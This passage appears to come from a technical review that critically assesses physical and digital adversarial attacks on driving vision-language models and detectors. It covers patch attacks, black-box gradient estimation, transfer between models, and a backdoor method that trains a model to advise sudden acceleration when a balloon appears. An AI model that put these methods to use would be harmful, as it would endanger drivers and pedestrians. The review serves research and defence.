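In the simulator, adding CAD's noise to the camera images lowered LMDrive's driving score from 49.3 to 40.0, averaged over three runs. The score is based on how much of the route the car completes and is reduced for infractions such as running red lights.

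LMDrive drove poorly even without an attack, completing 59.3% of the route on average. Under attack, that fell to 54.6%, a drop smaller than the 6.7-point spread between the unattacked runs. The infraction score, where 1 means no infractions, fell from 0.86 to 0.77.

In the same experiment, noise from ADvLM, made without access to LMDrive, lowered the driving score only to 47.0, with a spread of 3.9 points between runs. ADvLM's strong results in its own simulator test evidently depended on access to the model it was attacking.

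#### Thirty-six runs on a track

Wang and colleagues ran the physical test with two commercial robots, a JetBot and a LIMO, on a small track they had built. Dolphins processed the camera image and generated a command such as "Keep going straight". A second language model, LLaMA, converted the command into wheel speeds and steering angles.

The team photographed a three-dimensional stop sign and a second LIMO robot on the track, and optimised patches on those photographs. They printed the patches and attached them to the sign and the robot. Each vehicle drove three routes three times with patches and three times without, for a total of 36 runs. A run counted as a success if the vehicle completed the route without a collision.

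| Vehicle | Completed without patches | Completed with patches |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| LIMO | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Both | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

In one run, the LIMO drove straight into the robot carrying a patch. That run is much more direct evidence than the ADvLM test drive, because the pattern was on a physical object and reached the model through the vehicle's own camera.

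The share of routes completed fell by 61 percentage points, from 13 of 18 to 2 of 18. The Wilson intervals for those shares are 49% to 88% and 3% to 33%, and a related calculation gives an interval of about 29 to 78 points for the fall.

These intervals treat all the runs as independent, but repeated runs on one route share the same corners and the same patch. A more cautious approach is to count each of the six combinations of vehicle and route once. The robots completed fewer runs with patches in all six. If the patches did nothing and each combination was equally likely to get better or worse, all six would get worse one time in 64. So the patches probably harmed the driving, though the evidence is weaker than 36 independent runs would provide.

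The robots also failed in 5 of the 18 runs without patches, or 28%. At that rate, about 5 of the 16 failures with patches would have happened anyway, so the patches may have caused about 11.

Another experiment suggests that the normal failure rate could be much higher. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Bench2ADVLM*, drove the same two types of robot with Dolphins and did not attack them. The JetBot completed 34% of its runs and the LIMO 30%, over 50 runs each. (The results list ten runs per route, although the description of the method mentions three.)

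The routes differed, and crossing a boundary line also counted as a failure, so the figures can't be compared directly with CAD's. But if CAD's robots had driven that badly, they would have completed about 6 of 18 runs without patches instead of 13, and a fall to 2 with patches would be much less striking. OmniDrive, another driving VLM, completed 82% and 86% of its runs in *Bench2ADVLM*. A model that drives this well would fail far less often without patches, so testing the patches on it would make their effect easier to measure.

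CAD compared optimised patches only with no patches at all. Any printed sheet on a stop sign covers part of the sign. Testing a random pattern of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the optimisation and how much from hiding the sign or adding an unfamiliar object.

Wang and colleagues describe the JetBot bypassing the stop sign. Their definition would count this as a successful attack even if the vehicle hit nothing. The totals don't separate missed signs from collisions, or errors by Dolphins from errors by LLaMA.

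#### How close is a patch that fills 12% of the image?

The patches started at 12% of the original image size, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether that means area or width. The difference matters on a real road, as in the earlier example of a camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a 60-degree view, if the patch covers a whole sign 0.75 m wide.

If 12% is a share of the area, the patch is about 499 pixels wide and, by the pixel-size formula, the sign is 2.5 m from the camera. If it is a share of the width, the patch is 230 pixels wide and the sign is 5.4 m away. The second reading may be right, because the team gives patch sizes as shares of the side length in a set of altered sign images made for the same paper.

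Either distance is far too short for a car in traffic. At 50 km/h (about 30 mph), a car covers 5.4 m in about 0.4 seconds and needs roughly 15 m to brake. At 15 m, the sign would be only 83 pixels wide, or about 4% of the image's width. The patch would have to be about 2.1 m wide to fill 12% of the image's width at that distance, or 4.5 m wide if the 12% refers to area.

The robots approached the patches from various distances, so a patch may have taken effect before it filled 12% of the view, the starting size in the optimisation. The results don't include the distance at which the driving went wrong, which would be needed to scale the test up to a street.

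The tests also did not measure attacks at road speed. In *Bench2ADVLM*, the robots carried out each command for half a second before they sent the next image. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 m on each command, so the model would make only about three decisions between 30 m and 10 m from a sign. A slow robot gives the model many more images of the patch over the same distance, but also more chances to recover from a mistake.

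### Newer tests with small vehicles

Two experiments from 2026 added moving vehicles, but neither used a full-size car. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* tested a small ground vehicle that sent its images to a server, where GPT-4o or another general-purpose model chose among actions such as stopping or turning left. The tests took place in an office, in a building and on an outdoor road.

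Overall success rates were 80% to 98%, but they fell steeply with distance. For GPT-4o, the rate was 93% when the printed text was 1 m away and 36% at 5 m. Rates across the six models ranged from 5% to 36% at 5 m. On uneven grassland, which shook the camera and blurred the image, rates fell to 25% to 55%.

These rates measure the model's outputs, not the vehicle's movements, just as CHAI's printed test measured answers to photographs. The researchers don't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

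Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, measured steering directly. Their attack, JackZebra, puts a screen on the back of a vehicle driving ahead of the victim. The screen shows different patches meant to make the victim steer left, steer right or go straight. In the full version, a rear-facing camera monitors the victim's response, and software switches patches to correct the victim's path.

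The physical test used a Donkey Car, a small hobby robot, and a phone on the car in front to display the patches. The researchers told the victim to drive straight and showed it a fixed sequence of patches in two indoor settings. In the first, the average steering angle was 1.4 degrees without a patch, 20.5 degrees to the left with the left patch and 13.1 degrees to the right with the right patch. In the second, the average was 10 degrees to the right with the right patch, and the "straight" patch brought the steering back to almost zero.

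Steering that changes with the pattern on the screen is better evidence than a crash alone, because a general disturbance probably wouldn't push the car left and right on demand. However, the results cover only one short sequence in each setting, and the longer one lasted under 18 seconds. The planner in control, TCP, also has no language model.

Sun and colleagues attacked a driving VLM, SimLingo, but only in simulation. With access to the model's weights, they diverted it to their chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. On one route they also varied the weather and light, and the attack fell short in 3 of 14 conditions. Heavy rain blurred the patch in two of them, and in the third, a low sun reflected off the screen and shifted its colours. On a real street, such conditions would affect a bright screen and a printed sheet differently.

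Other new work uses only images. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a competition in which teams attacked driving models through questions about six camera views, with a hidden model in the second phase. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a VLM drive a full-size car past a printed attack. Tests of commercial sign recognition have used production cars, but those systems aren't VLMs.

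### A full-size car in adversarial camouflage

*Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (Di, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what happens to an optimised pattern at full scale. The study tested object detectors on a Peugeot 307 wrapped in a printed adversarial texture and compared the results with a digital version.

They started with a texture that earlier research had optimised on a 3D model of a different car to hide that car from the YOLOv3 detector. To fit it to the Peugeot, they matched the two cars part by part, scaled the pattern separately for the doors, bonnet and roof, and blended the seams. The pattern had previously been printed for a 1:24 scale model, so they used an image-enhancement network to enlarge it. They chose a matte plastic film to reduce reflections.

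The team parked the car outdoors, facing north, south, east and west in turn, and photographed it from all around at two distances and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They ran six standard detectors on the resulting 394 daytime photographs, some taken with the film and some without. The table shows how often three of the detectors missed the car.

| Detector | Digital car, original texture | Digital car, camouflaged | Real car, normal paint | Real car, camouflaged |
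|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% | 59.5% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% | 63.2% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The camouflage raised the share of cars YOLOv5 missed by about 31 percentage points in the digital test and 13 on the real car. Even without camouflage, the detectors missed the digital car much more often, so a fairer comparison counts only the cars they would otherwise have found. The camouflage hid 43% of those from YOLOv5 in the digital test and 14% in reality. The share fell from 48% to 6% for YOLOv8 and from 58% to 2.5% for RT-DETR.

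The camouflage may not have caused some of these small effects. Two other detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the camouflaged car less often than the plain one, by 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points. Di and colleagues suggest that the week between the two photo sessions may have contributed. If a change of session can shift the miss rate by about three points, RT-DETR's increase of 2.5 points is weak evidence that the camouflage worked on it. YOLOv5's increase of 13 points is harder to explain that way.

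The attack also weakened as the light faded. In 200 more photographs, taken between late afternoon and twilight, YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car only 7.6% of the time. Di and colleagues think the camera recorded less of the fine pattern, so the detectors relied on the outline, wheels and windows. From a drone, where the wrapped roof filled most of the view, detectors labelled the car as a snowboard or a mobile phone, but there were only 26 of these pictures.

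#### What carries over to driving VLMs

The drop in an attack's effectiveness from physical steps is the result most likely to apply to driving VLMs, because those steps happen before any model receives the image. The pattern has to be fitted to a different car, enlarged, printed and photographed in changing light. A texture made to fool a driving VLM, such as the one in the Universal Camouflage Attack, would go through the same process.

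The size of the loss doesn't carry over to attacks on driving VLMs. Part of it came from using a texture optimised for YOLOv3 against other detectors, and an attacker who optimised for the target model and car could lose less. A driving VLM could also recognise the car and still give bad driving advice, and even a zero miss rate for a detector would be little evidence against that kind of error.

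The Peugeot was also parked, and people photographed it from all sides. A following car would see mainly its back, from a lower and narrower range of angles. That could help or hurt the attack, depending on how much of the pattern is on the boot and bumper and how clearly the rear window, lights and wheels reveal what it is.

### The physical tests side by side

The papers give no speed in their main text for any of the four tests with moving vehicles. The last column uses the five levels of realism. The Peugeot is a production car, but it only carried the pattern and was not used for perception or driving, so its test belongs with those on printed objects that researchers photographed.

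| Test | Vehicle | Speed | Carrier of the attack | Trials | Failures without attack | Level of realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADvLM | Automated test vehicle driven by Dolphins | Not given | None; noise in the camera data | 10 runs with attack, 10 without | 0 of 10 | 1: altered data stream |
| CAD | JetBot and LIMO robots driven by Dolphins and LLaMA | Not given | Printed patches on a stop sign and a robot | 18 runs with attack, 18 without | 5 of 18 | 4: moving test vehicle |
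| Printed text for navigation | Small ground vehicle with six general-purpose VLMs | Not given | Text on a bag, book, poster or screen | Not given | Not given | 4, but scored on the model's output |
| JackZebra | Donkey Car driven by a planner without language | Not given | Phone screen on the car ahead | One patch sequence in each of two settings | Average steering within 1.4 degrees of straight | 4: moving test vehicle |
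| Adversarial camouflage | Peugeot 307, photographed for object detectors | Parked | Printed film over the bodywork | 394 daytime photographs | YOLOv5 missed 3.9% | 3: printed object, photographed |

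## How much must the attacker know about the model?

The CAD patches stopped small robots from finishing their routes even though the team had optimised them on CLIP, an open image encoder, rather than on Dolphins, the model that controlled the robots. Someone attacking a car on a public road would also need patches that work on a model they weren't optimised on, because carmakers don't usually publish the models they install. The table lists five kinds of access to the model, from most to least.

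| Access | What the attacker can do | Realistic for a closed, regularly updated car? |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Calculate how every pixel affects the output | Only after a leak, or if the car runs an open model unchanged |
| Unlimited queries | Send any image, read the answer and improve the pattern step by step | Hardly, since the car offers no such interface |
| A few queries | Check a finished design, or choose between several | Yes, with access to a similar car |
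| A similar open model | Optimise on that model and rely on transfer | Yes |
| Visible behaviour | See whether the car brakes or swerves | Yes, but it reveals very little |

It is more plausible than it was a few years ago that an attacker would have the model's full weights, because some driving models from industry are now public. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, but corrupted only their text input, not the camera images. A carmaker would probably train such a model further on its own data, so the attacker would have a closely related model rather than the exact one in the car.

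Query attacks suit general-purpose models, which anyone can use through a paid interface. Someone who owned the right car might feed images to its computer on a bench, but no driving-VLM study described so far has tried this. CHAI also needed the operator's system prompt. The attacker has to make the queries before the attack, since a driving model runs so often that trying several inputs at every step would be unrealistic, as Teymoorianfard and colleagues point out. If a software update then replaces the model, a pattern tuned on the old version has to work on the new one too.

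### Estimating a gradient from answers alone

An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate that direction from the model's answers. The program adds a random noise pattern to the current patch and queries the model, then subtracts the same noise and queries it again. If adding the noise brought the answer closer to the attacker's goal, the patch moves that way. Averaging over $N$ noise patterns gives

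$$g=\frac{1}{2N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)-J(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i)\big]\,\epsilon_i,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha g$$

Here $\theta$ is the patch, $\epsilon_i$ is a noise pattern, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The loss $J$ is lower when the answer is closer to what the attacker wants.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used NES against an image classifier. Estimating a single gradient by testing each pixel value separately would have taken 536,406 queries. NES needed far fewer for a whole attack, but the number depended heavily on how much of the classifier's output the attacker could see.

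| What the classifier reveals | Attacks that produced the chosen label | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for every label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

An attacker who can see only whether a car brakes gets about as much information as the last row of the table describes. If each drive past a new pattern took five minutes, 2.7 million drives would take about 26 years.

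A VLM that answers in sentences gives an attacker more information. Fernandez and colleagues at Clemson University used CLIP's text encoder to measure how closely each answer resembled a sentence recommending the unsafe action, which gave them a graded score even though the models reported no probabilities. They ran 150 steps with 20 noise patterns per step and two queries per pattern, or about 6,000 queries per patch. They also averaged each candidate over five random changes of position, brightness and contrast. If each version needed its own query, the total was 30,000, or just over eight hours at one answer per second.

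It is surprising that the search worked so well if its noise strength of 0.1 means a tenth of the brightness range. Resizing the frame for Dolphins would then cancel most of the random change in each trial. Only about one brightness level out of 255 would remain when the car is 10 m from the crosswalk, which is very little to change the wording of an answer.

### Three driving models in a simulator

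The Clemson team tested three open models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in CARLA. OmniDrive combines the EVA-02-L encoder with the language model LLaMA2-7B. LeapVAD uses the VLM Qwen-VL to list the critical objects in the scene, then decides through either a fast process or a slower one that reasons at more length.

In the bus-shelter scene described earlier, the patch was meant to make the model recommend driving on towards a pedestrian. In the other scene, the car was travelling at 85 km/h in the right-hand lane of a highway, beside a concrete barrier. A patch 2 m wide and 1 m high on a roadside billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier. Both patches were simulated objects, which is the second level of realism.

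| Model | Unsafe advice, crosswalk | Unsafe advice, highway | Unsafe advice, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, without → with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% | 92.3% → 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% | 89.7% → 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% | 94.6% → 48.2% |

With the patch in view, LeapVAD's output mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of video frames and included the unsafe advice in 68.4%. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 16.6% of frames had both. The patch can therefore change the advice even when the output still mentions the pedestrian on the crossing.

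Some reported details of the highway test are inconsistent. The patch came into view at 80 m, which the car covers in 3.4 seconds. Sampling every half second would give about seven frames, but the paper reports 8 to 12 per run and an average of 7.8 consecutive wrong answers from LeapVAD. The speed, distance or sampling must have differed from the description. The comparison runs also had no patch, so they can't show whether any strange, colourful panel would have had the same effect as the optimised pattern.

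#### A patch made for one model, tested on another

The team's second paper is *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026). *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) cites it as SAE paper 2026-01-0170. SAE, the engineering society that publishes it, lists that number on its website under a different title, *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, with an abstract about Dolphins alone.

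The second study used the same two scenes. The team made a patch for each model and tested each patch on all three models, with five simulated drives per combination. In each cell of the table, the crosswalk result comes first and the highway result second.

| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0%, 78.3% | 58.3%, 61.7% | 62.1%, 65.4% |
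| OmniDrive | 61.7%, 64.2% | 84.4%, 85.7% | 68.5%, 70.8% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2%, 68.1% | 72.1%, 74.3% | 71.7%, 73.9% |

Every patch worked on the other models in more than half of the frames. Fernandez and colleagues summarise this as a transfer rate, which divides a patch's success on the new model by its success on the model it was made for:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{ii}}$$

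The paper reports transfer rates of 73% to 91%. It concludes that attacks transfer more easily between models that share a CLIP-type encoder, as it says Dolphins and LeapVAD do, and that OmniDrive's different encoder partially isolates it. The table doesn't support this well. At the crosswalk, LeapVAD's patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD, so the transfer rate by the paper's own formula is 101%. The paper gives 85%, the result of dividing by OmniDrive's figure instead.

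Always dividing by the success rate of a patch made for the target would be more useful in practice, because it would show how much success an attacker loses by not having the right model. Across both scenes, a patch made for another model achieved 69% to 96% of the success of one made for the target. By this measure, OmniDrive's patch transferred best on average, although the paper ranks it last.

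Other results suggest that small differences between the cells mean little. The team also optimised a universal patch on all three models at once, and it succeeded in 64.3% of cases on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. The patch optimised on LeapVAD alone did better on all three. The two Clemson papers also give different figures for OmniDrive at the crosswalk. The first reports 71.8%, but it mentions queries only to Dolphins, so it is unclear which model the team used to make the patch. The matching figure in the second paper is 58.3% if they used Dolphins and 84.4% if they used OmniDrive. Both are about 13 points from the first paper's figure.

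Patches probably transfer between these models in CARLA, since the models rarely gave unsafe advice without a patch. How well they transfer is uncertain, and neither study printed its patches.

### Disturbing the motion between frames

Most transfer attacks treat a video as separate pictures. The attack that Bin Jahlan and colleagues published in October 2026 also targets the connection between consecutive frames, because a video model uses it to work out what is moving.

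The first stage picks the frames that best match captions of the video, uses a detector to find vehicles and other objects in them, and adds noise only to those objects. It computes the noise on TCL, an open model that links images and text. The second stage adds noise where the detected objects have moved between neighbouring frames, using LanguageBind, an open video encoder built on CLIP, as its surrogate. The noise pushes the video's features away from the captions and makes the features of successive frames less alike. The attack never used the target models' internals, but one target, Video-LLaVA, generated some of the captions that guided it.

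They tested 800 dashboard videos from the BDD100K collection and 85 scenes from nuScenes.

| Target | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

The second stage greatly increased success on the two general-purpose models but made no difference to Dolphins on BDD100K. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from targeting motion, because the second stage also adds more noise. On BDD100K, it lowered the structural similarity between altered and original frames from 0.93 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. The first stage alone was not a large improvement over ordinary PGD noise computed on the same surrogate, which succeeded on 47.2% of videos with Video-LLaVA.

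The attack counted as a success if the model's description of the altered video shared fewer than half its words with its description of the original. That would include a harmless rewording that changed enough words, but not a single wrong word, such as "green" instead of "red". Dolphins may have scored lower partly because training on driving videos limited the vocabulary of its descriptions. The attack changes pixels in recorded video, which is the first level of realism, and it adds noise to the moving edges of other people's cars, which a poster can't do.

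### Do shared open components make transfer easier?

Many VLMs reuse a small number of open image encoders, so an attacker may be able to download an important part of an otherwise closed system. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) showed that faint noise computed on CLIP's encoder also fooled models built on CLIP for image segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering, even though the attacker didn't optimise for any of those tasks.

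How similar two models need to be can be put more exactly. *When Robots Obey the Patch* assumes that the target's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, given by a matrix $A$, and derives

$$\|\Delta g\|_2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon$$

A patch that shifts the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$ must shift the target's by at least this much. The bound resembles VEAttack's for the alignment layer, but has an extra term, $\varepsilon$, which is an upper limit on how much the patch can change the error of the linear fit. For the robot models in that study, a linear fit explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features. That is enough for some transfer, but if the remaining error is large, the right-hand side falls below zero and the inequality no longer guarantees any shift. According to the same paper, earlier robot patches lost much of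 their effect on unfamiliar designs and on fine-tuned versions (copies trained further for a particular job).

Attacks transfer less well to models whose encoder differs from the one used to compute the attack. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a CLIP encoder to compute noise of up to 8 brightness levels, then tested it on models they hadn't queried. The noise changed the meaning of captions in 55.4% of cases on LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, but in 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3, which are built differently. The strongest earlier method's rate fell similarly, from 46.0% to about 31%.

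Two models that share an encoder can still rely on different parts of an image, so an attack designed on one may alter areas that matter little to the other. One study compared the fifth of the image that mattered most to CLIP with the fifth that mattered most to LLaVA. The area in both, divided by the area in either, was 0.112, about the same as for two random selections (0.111). The study's attack therefore concentrates its noise on the things a caption of the image mentions, such as a dog or a face, because different models are more likely to rely on those areas.

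An attacker can also compensate by optimising on several surrogates. With three versions of CLIP and random changes to the input, the same attack succeeded on 80.0% of images with GPT-4o, 66.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. Closed weights evidently don't protect a model from this kind of noise. But the noise covered the whole image, and any substantial change to the caption counted as a success. Making a closed model give one particular wrong answer is harder. According to Ilyas and colleagues, an earlier attack that combined several surrogates succeeded with only 18% of its targeted images against a commercial classifier. PhysPatch's phantom stop sign appeared in 11% to 40% of answers.

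There is less evidence on the effect of fine-tuning for driving. Dolphins resisted the October 2026 attack better than the two general-purpose models did, and Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that its specialised training helped. Its encoder is a version of CLIP, as is the core of their second surrogate, so if a shared encoder makes attacks transfer, Dolphins should have been easy to attack. But Dolphins also has a different language model and a different way of combining images with text, which could explain its resistance. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning would require attacking Dolphins and OpenFlamingo, the general-purpose model it is based on, with the same noise. ADvLM's noise also lost more than half its effect when transferred between Dolphins and DriveLM, which are both driving models.

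On balance, shared encoders help an attacker disturb an unknown model more than they help control what it does. This difference matters for a carmaker's own system, whose encoder, training data and output stage may all differ from those of public models. The Clemson patches are the main evidence for targeted transfer between driving VLMs, so repeating that experiment with printed patches would be more useful than another test with image noise.

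### A red balloon and a tampered model

In all the attacks so far, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and has to craft an object that fools it. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents BadVLMDriver, which changes the model instead and uses an everyday object. The attacker trains the VLM to give dangerous advice whenever that object appears, then supplies the model to a carmaker. This is a backdoor attack, and the object is its trigger. The attacker doesn't have to print a pattern or worry about lost texture, because the model only has to recognise a balloon or a traffic cone.

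Ni and colleagues started with 3,000 street images from nuScenes. An image-editing model added the trigger to each one. The unmodified VLM then said what it would do in the edited scene, and a language model rewrote its answer so that the recommended action became sudden braking or sudden acceleration. The team trained the VLM on these examples together with the original images and its normal answers:

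$$\mathcal L=-\alpha\sum_{\text{with trigger}}\log p_\theta(\text{dangerous answer})\;-\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{without}}\log p_\theta(\text{normal answer})$$

The weight $\alpha$ balances learning the trigger against behaving normally without it. When the team left out the second term, the model gave the dangerous advice on at least 96% of ordinary images.

With the balloon as the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration in 89.5% of edited test images, and MiniGPT-4 did so in 78.7%. The other four objects were less reliable on average, and a fire hydrant worked on LLaVA-1.5 in only 57.8% of images. The team also took or found online 100 real photographs of people with red balloons. LLaVA-1.5 recommended accelerating in 92 of them (95% interval about 85% to 96%). This test used photographs of a real object, which makes it comparable to the third level of realism, but no vehicle acted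 on the model's advice.

The backdoor was almost undetectable on a general question-answering benchmark, where the tampered models scored at least 79.55, compared with 79.83 for the clean one. A road test might expose it sooner, because the balloon-triggered version of LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration on 1.1% of images with no balloon. At two decisions per second, that would be roughly one false command every 45 seconds, though the mistakes would tend to come in bursts because similar frames produce similar errors. Another run in the same paper had a rate of 0.3%, or about one false command every three minutes.

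The attacker also gives up control over when the backdoor works. Any real balloon sets it off, no matter who is holding it, and a carmaker that trains the supplied model further may remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. When the team fine-tuned a backdoored LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 clean driving images, the model's response to the trigger, a football in that test, fell almost to zero. The team argues that this is too much work for a company that relies on outside suppliers. But they used the same number of street images to plant the backdoor, and a company adapting a general-purpose VLM to its own cameras would probably train on far more.

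## Does a wrong output become a wrong manoeuvre?

The models that Ni and colleagues tampered with produced recommendations to accelerate suddenly, but no car carried them out. In a working vehicle, there are several steps between a wrong output and a crash, and any of them may cancel the error.

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records the sign many times. A tracking component links the detections from successive frames into one object and keeps that object for a short time if the detector misses it. The planner decides where the car should stop, and the controller works the brakes. A car that slows at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of

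$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking hard (6 m/s²) stops in about 10 m from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. With gentle braking (3.4 m/s²), the distances are about 18, 26 and 36 m. To make the car run a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the sign hidden until the car is closer than its braking distance. Hiding the sign only after that point achieves little, because the car has already started to brake.

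Processing after the model's output can also prevent a wrong manoeuvre. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial patches on three complete driving agents, none of them a VLM, in the CARLA simulator. Two of the agents compare the model's waypoints with the next GPS target on the route, and steer towards the target if the waypoints point too far away from it. The patches, made with full access to the models, could cause wrong steering predictions, but these rules and the PID controllers sometimes cancelled the error. Patches meant to stop the car worked across agents more often than patches meant to steer it. One likely reason is that checking against the GPS route can catch a wrong turn but not an unnecessary stop.

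### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine (a different team from the one behind CAD) measured how much of a stop-sign attack's effect remains after these steps. Their 2023 study tested RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, in five pairings with four object detectors. They printed full-size signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m. For each stretch of road, usually 5 m long, they took at least 400 frames and calculated the share in which the detector found the sign.

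They then had a simulated car approach a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph. Its software combined a standard tracker with a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The simulation randomly deleted detections of the sign at the rate measured on the real road for each distance.

The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over all distances. The detection rates by distance explain why no attack made the car cross the stop line in any of the ten runs at each speed.

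| Distance | YOLOv2, plain sign | YOLOv2, RP2 attack | YOLOv5, plain sign | YOLOv5, FTE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |

The 71% is for RP2 on YOLOv2, and the attack didn't cause most of those misses. YOLOv2 never detected even the plain sign beyond 20 m, so by the same average it missed the plain sign in 66% of frames. Between 10 and 20 m, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

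FTE did affect YOLOv5, but mainly beyond 20 m. At 30 mph, the car still had plenty of time to detect the sign before the 15 m braking point, and the tracker then retained it.

The simulation deletes detections at random, independently in each frame. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, and a long run of misses is more likely to make a tracker drop the sign, so the simulation may understate the attacks' effect. This probably mattered little for FTE on YOLOv5, because the detector found almost every sign just before the braking point.

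### An attack built around the braking distance

The Irvine team then changed how the attacks train, in two ways. Earlier attacks practised on signs of all sizes equally often, but a car at steady speed spends most of its approach with the sign looking small. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ has a width in the image of $s = fL/D$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If the car starts at distance $D_0$ with speed $v$ and records $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames before the sign reaches size $s$ is

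$$F=\Big(D_0-\frac{fL}{s}\Big)\frac{\eta}{v},\qquad \frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta fL}{v\,s^2}$$

The frequency of a given size is therefore proportional to $1/s^2$, and the new attack samples sizes in that proportion. The second change limits training to the distances that matter, from where the detector can first find a plain sign to where the car has to brake.

The table shows the share of ten simulated runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It leaves out speeds at which the car also failed to stop for a plain sign.

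| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes only | Critical distances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

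Violations rose from zero to an average of about 70%. The success rate per frame rose much less, from 41% to 62% for FTE on YOLOv5, so an average over frames gives little idea of whether a car will stop. The 10% result also needed an extra term that made the pattern smoother.

Attacks worked better on faster cars. At 35 mph the car has to brake about 20 m from the sign, and the new YOLOv5 pattern hid the sign in at least 93% of frames beyond that distance. At 25 mph the pattern also has to work between 10 and 15 m, where it hid the sign in only 4% of frames before the smoothing.

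The original attacks' zero violation rate also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph with gentle braking, violations occurred in 20% of runs with the original FTE pattern under Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% under those of Autoware, another open driving system. With hard braking, there were none. The attack may not have caused all of the violations under gentle braking, because a gentle stop takes 36 m and YOLOv5 detected even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m.

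Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. Collisions occurred in 47% of simulated runs with an existing adversarial T-shirt and in 82% with a redesigned one. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the shirts caused.

These attacks needed full access to the detector, and the driving took place in a simulator. They show that a wrong output can persist through tracking and planning if the attacker designs the attack around the braking distance. Most of the attacks on driving VLMs described so far were not designed this way.

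### Thirty attacks on four commercial cars

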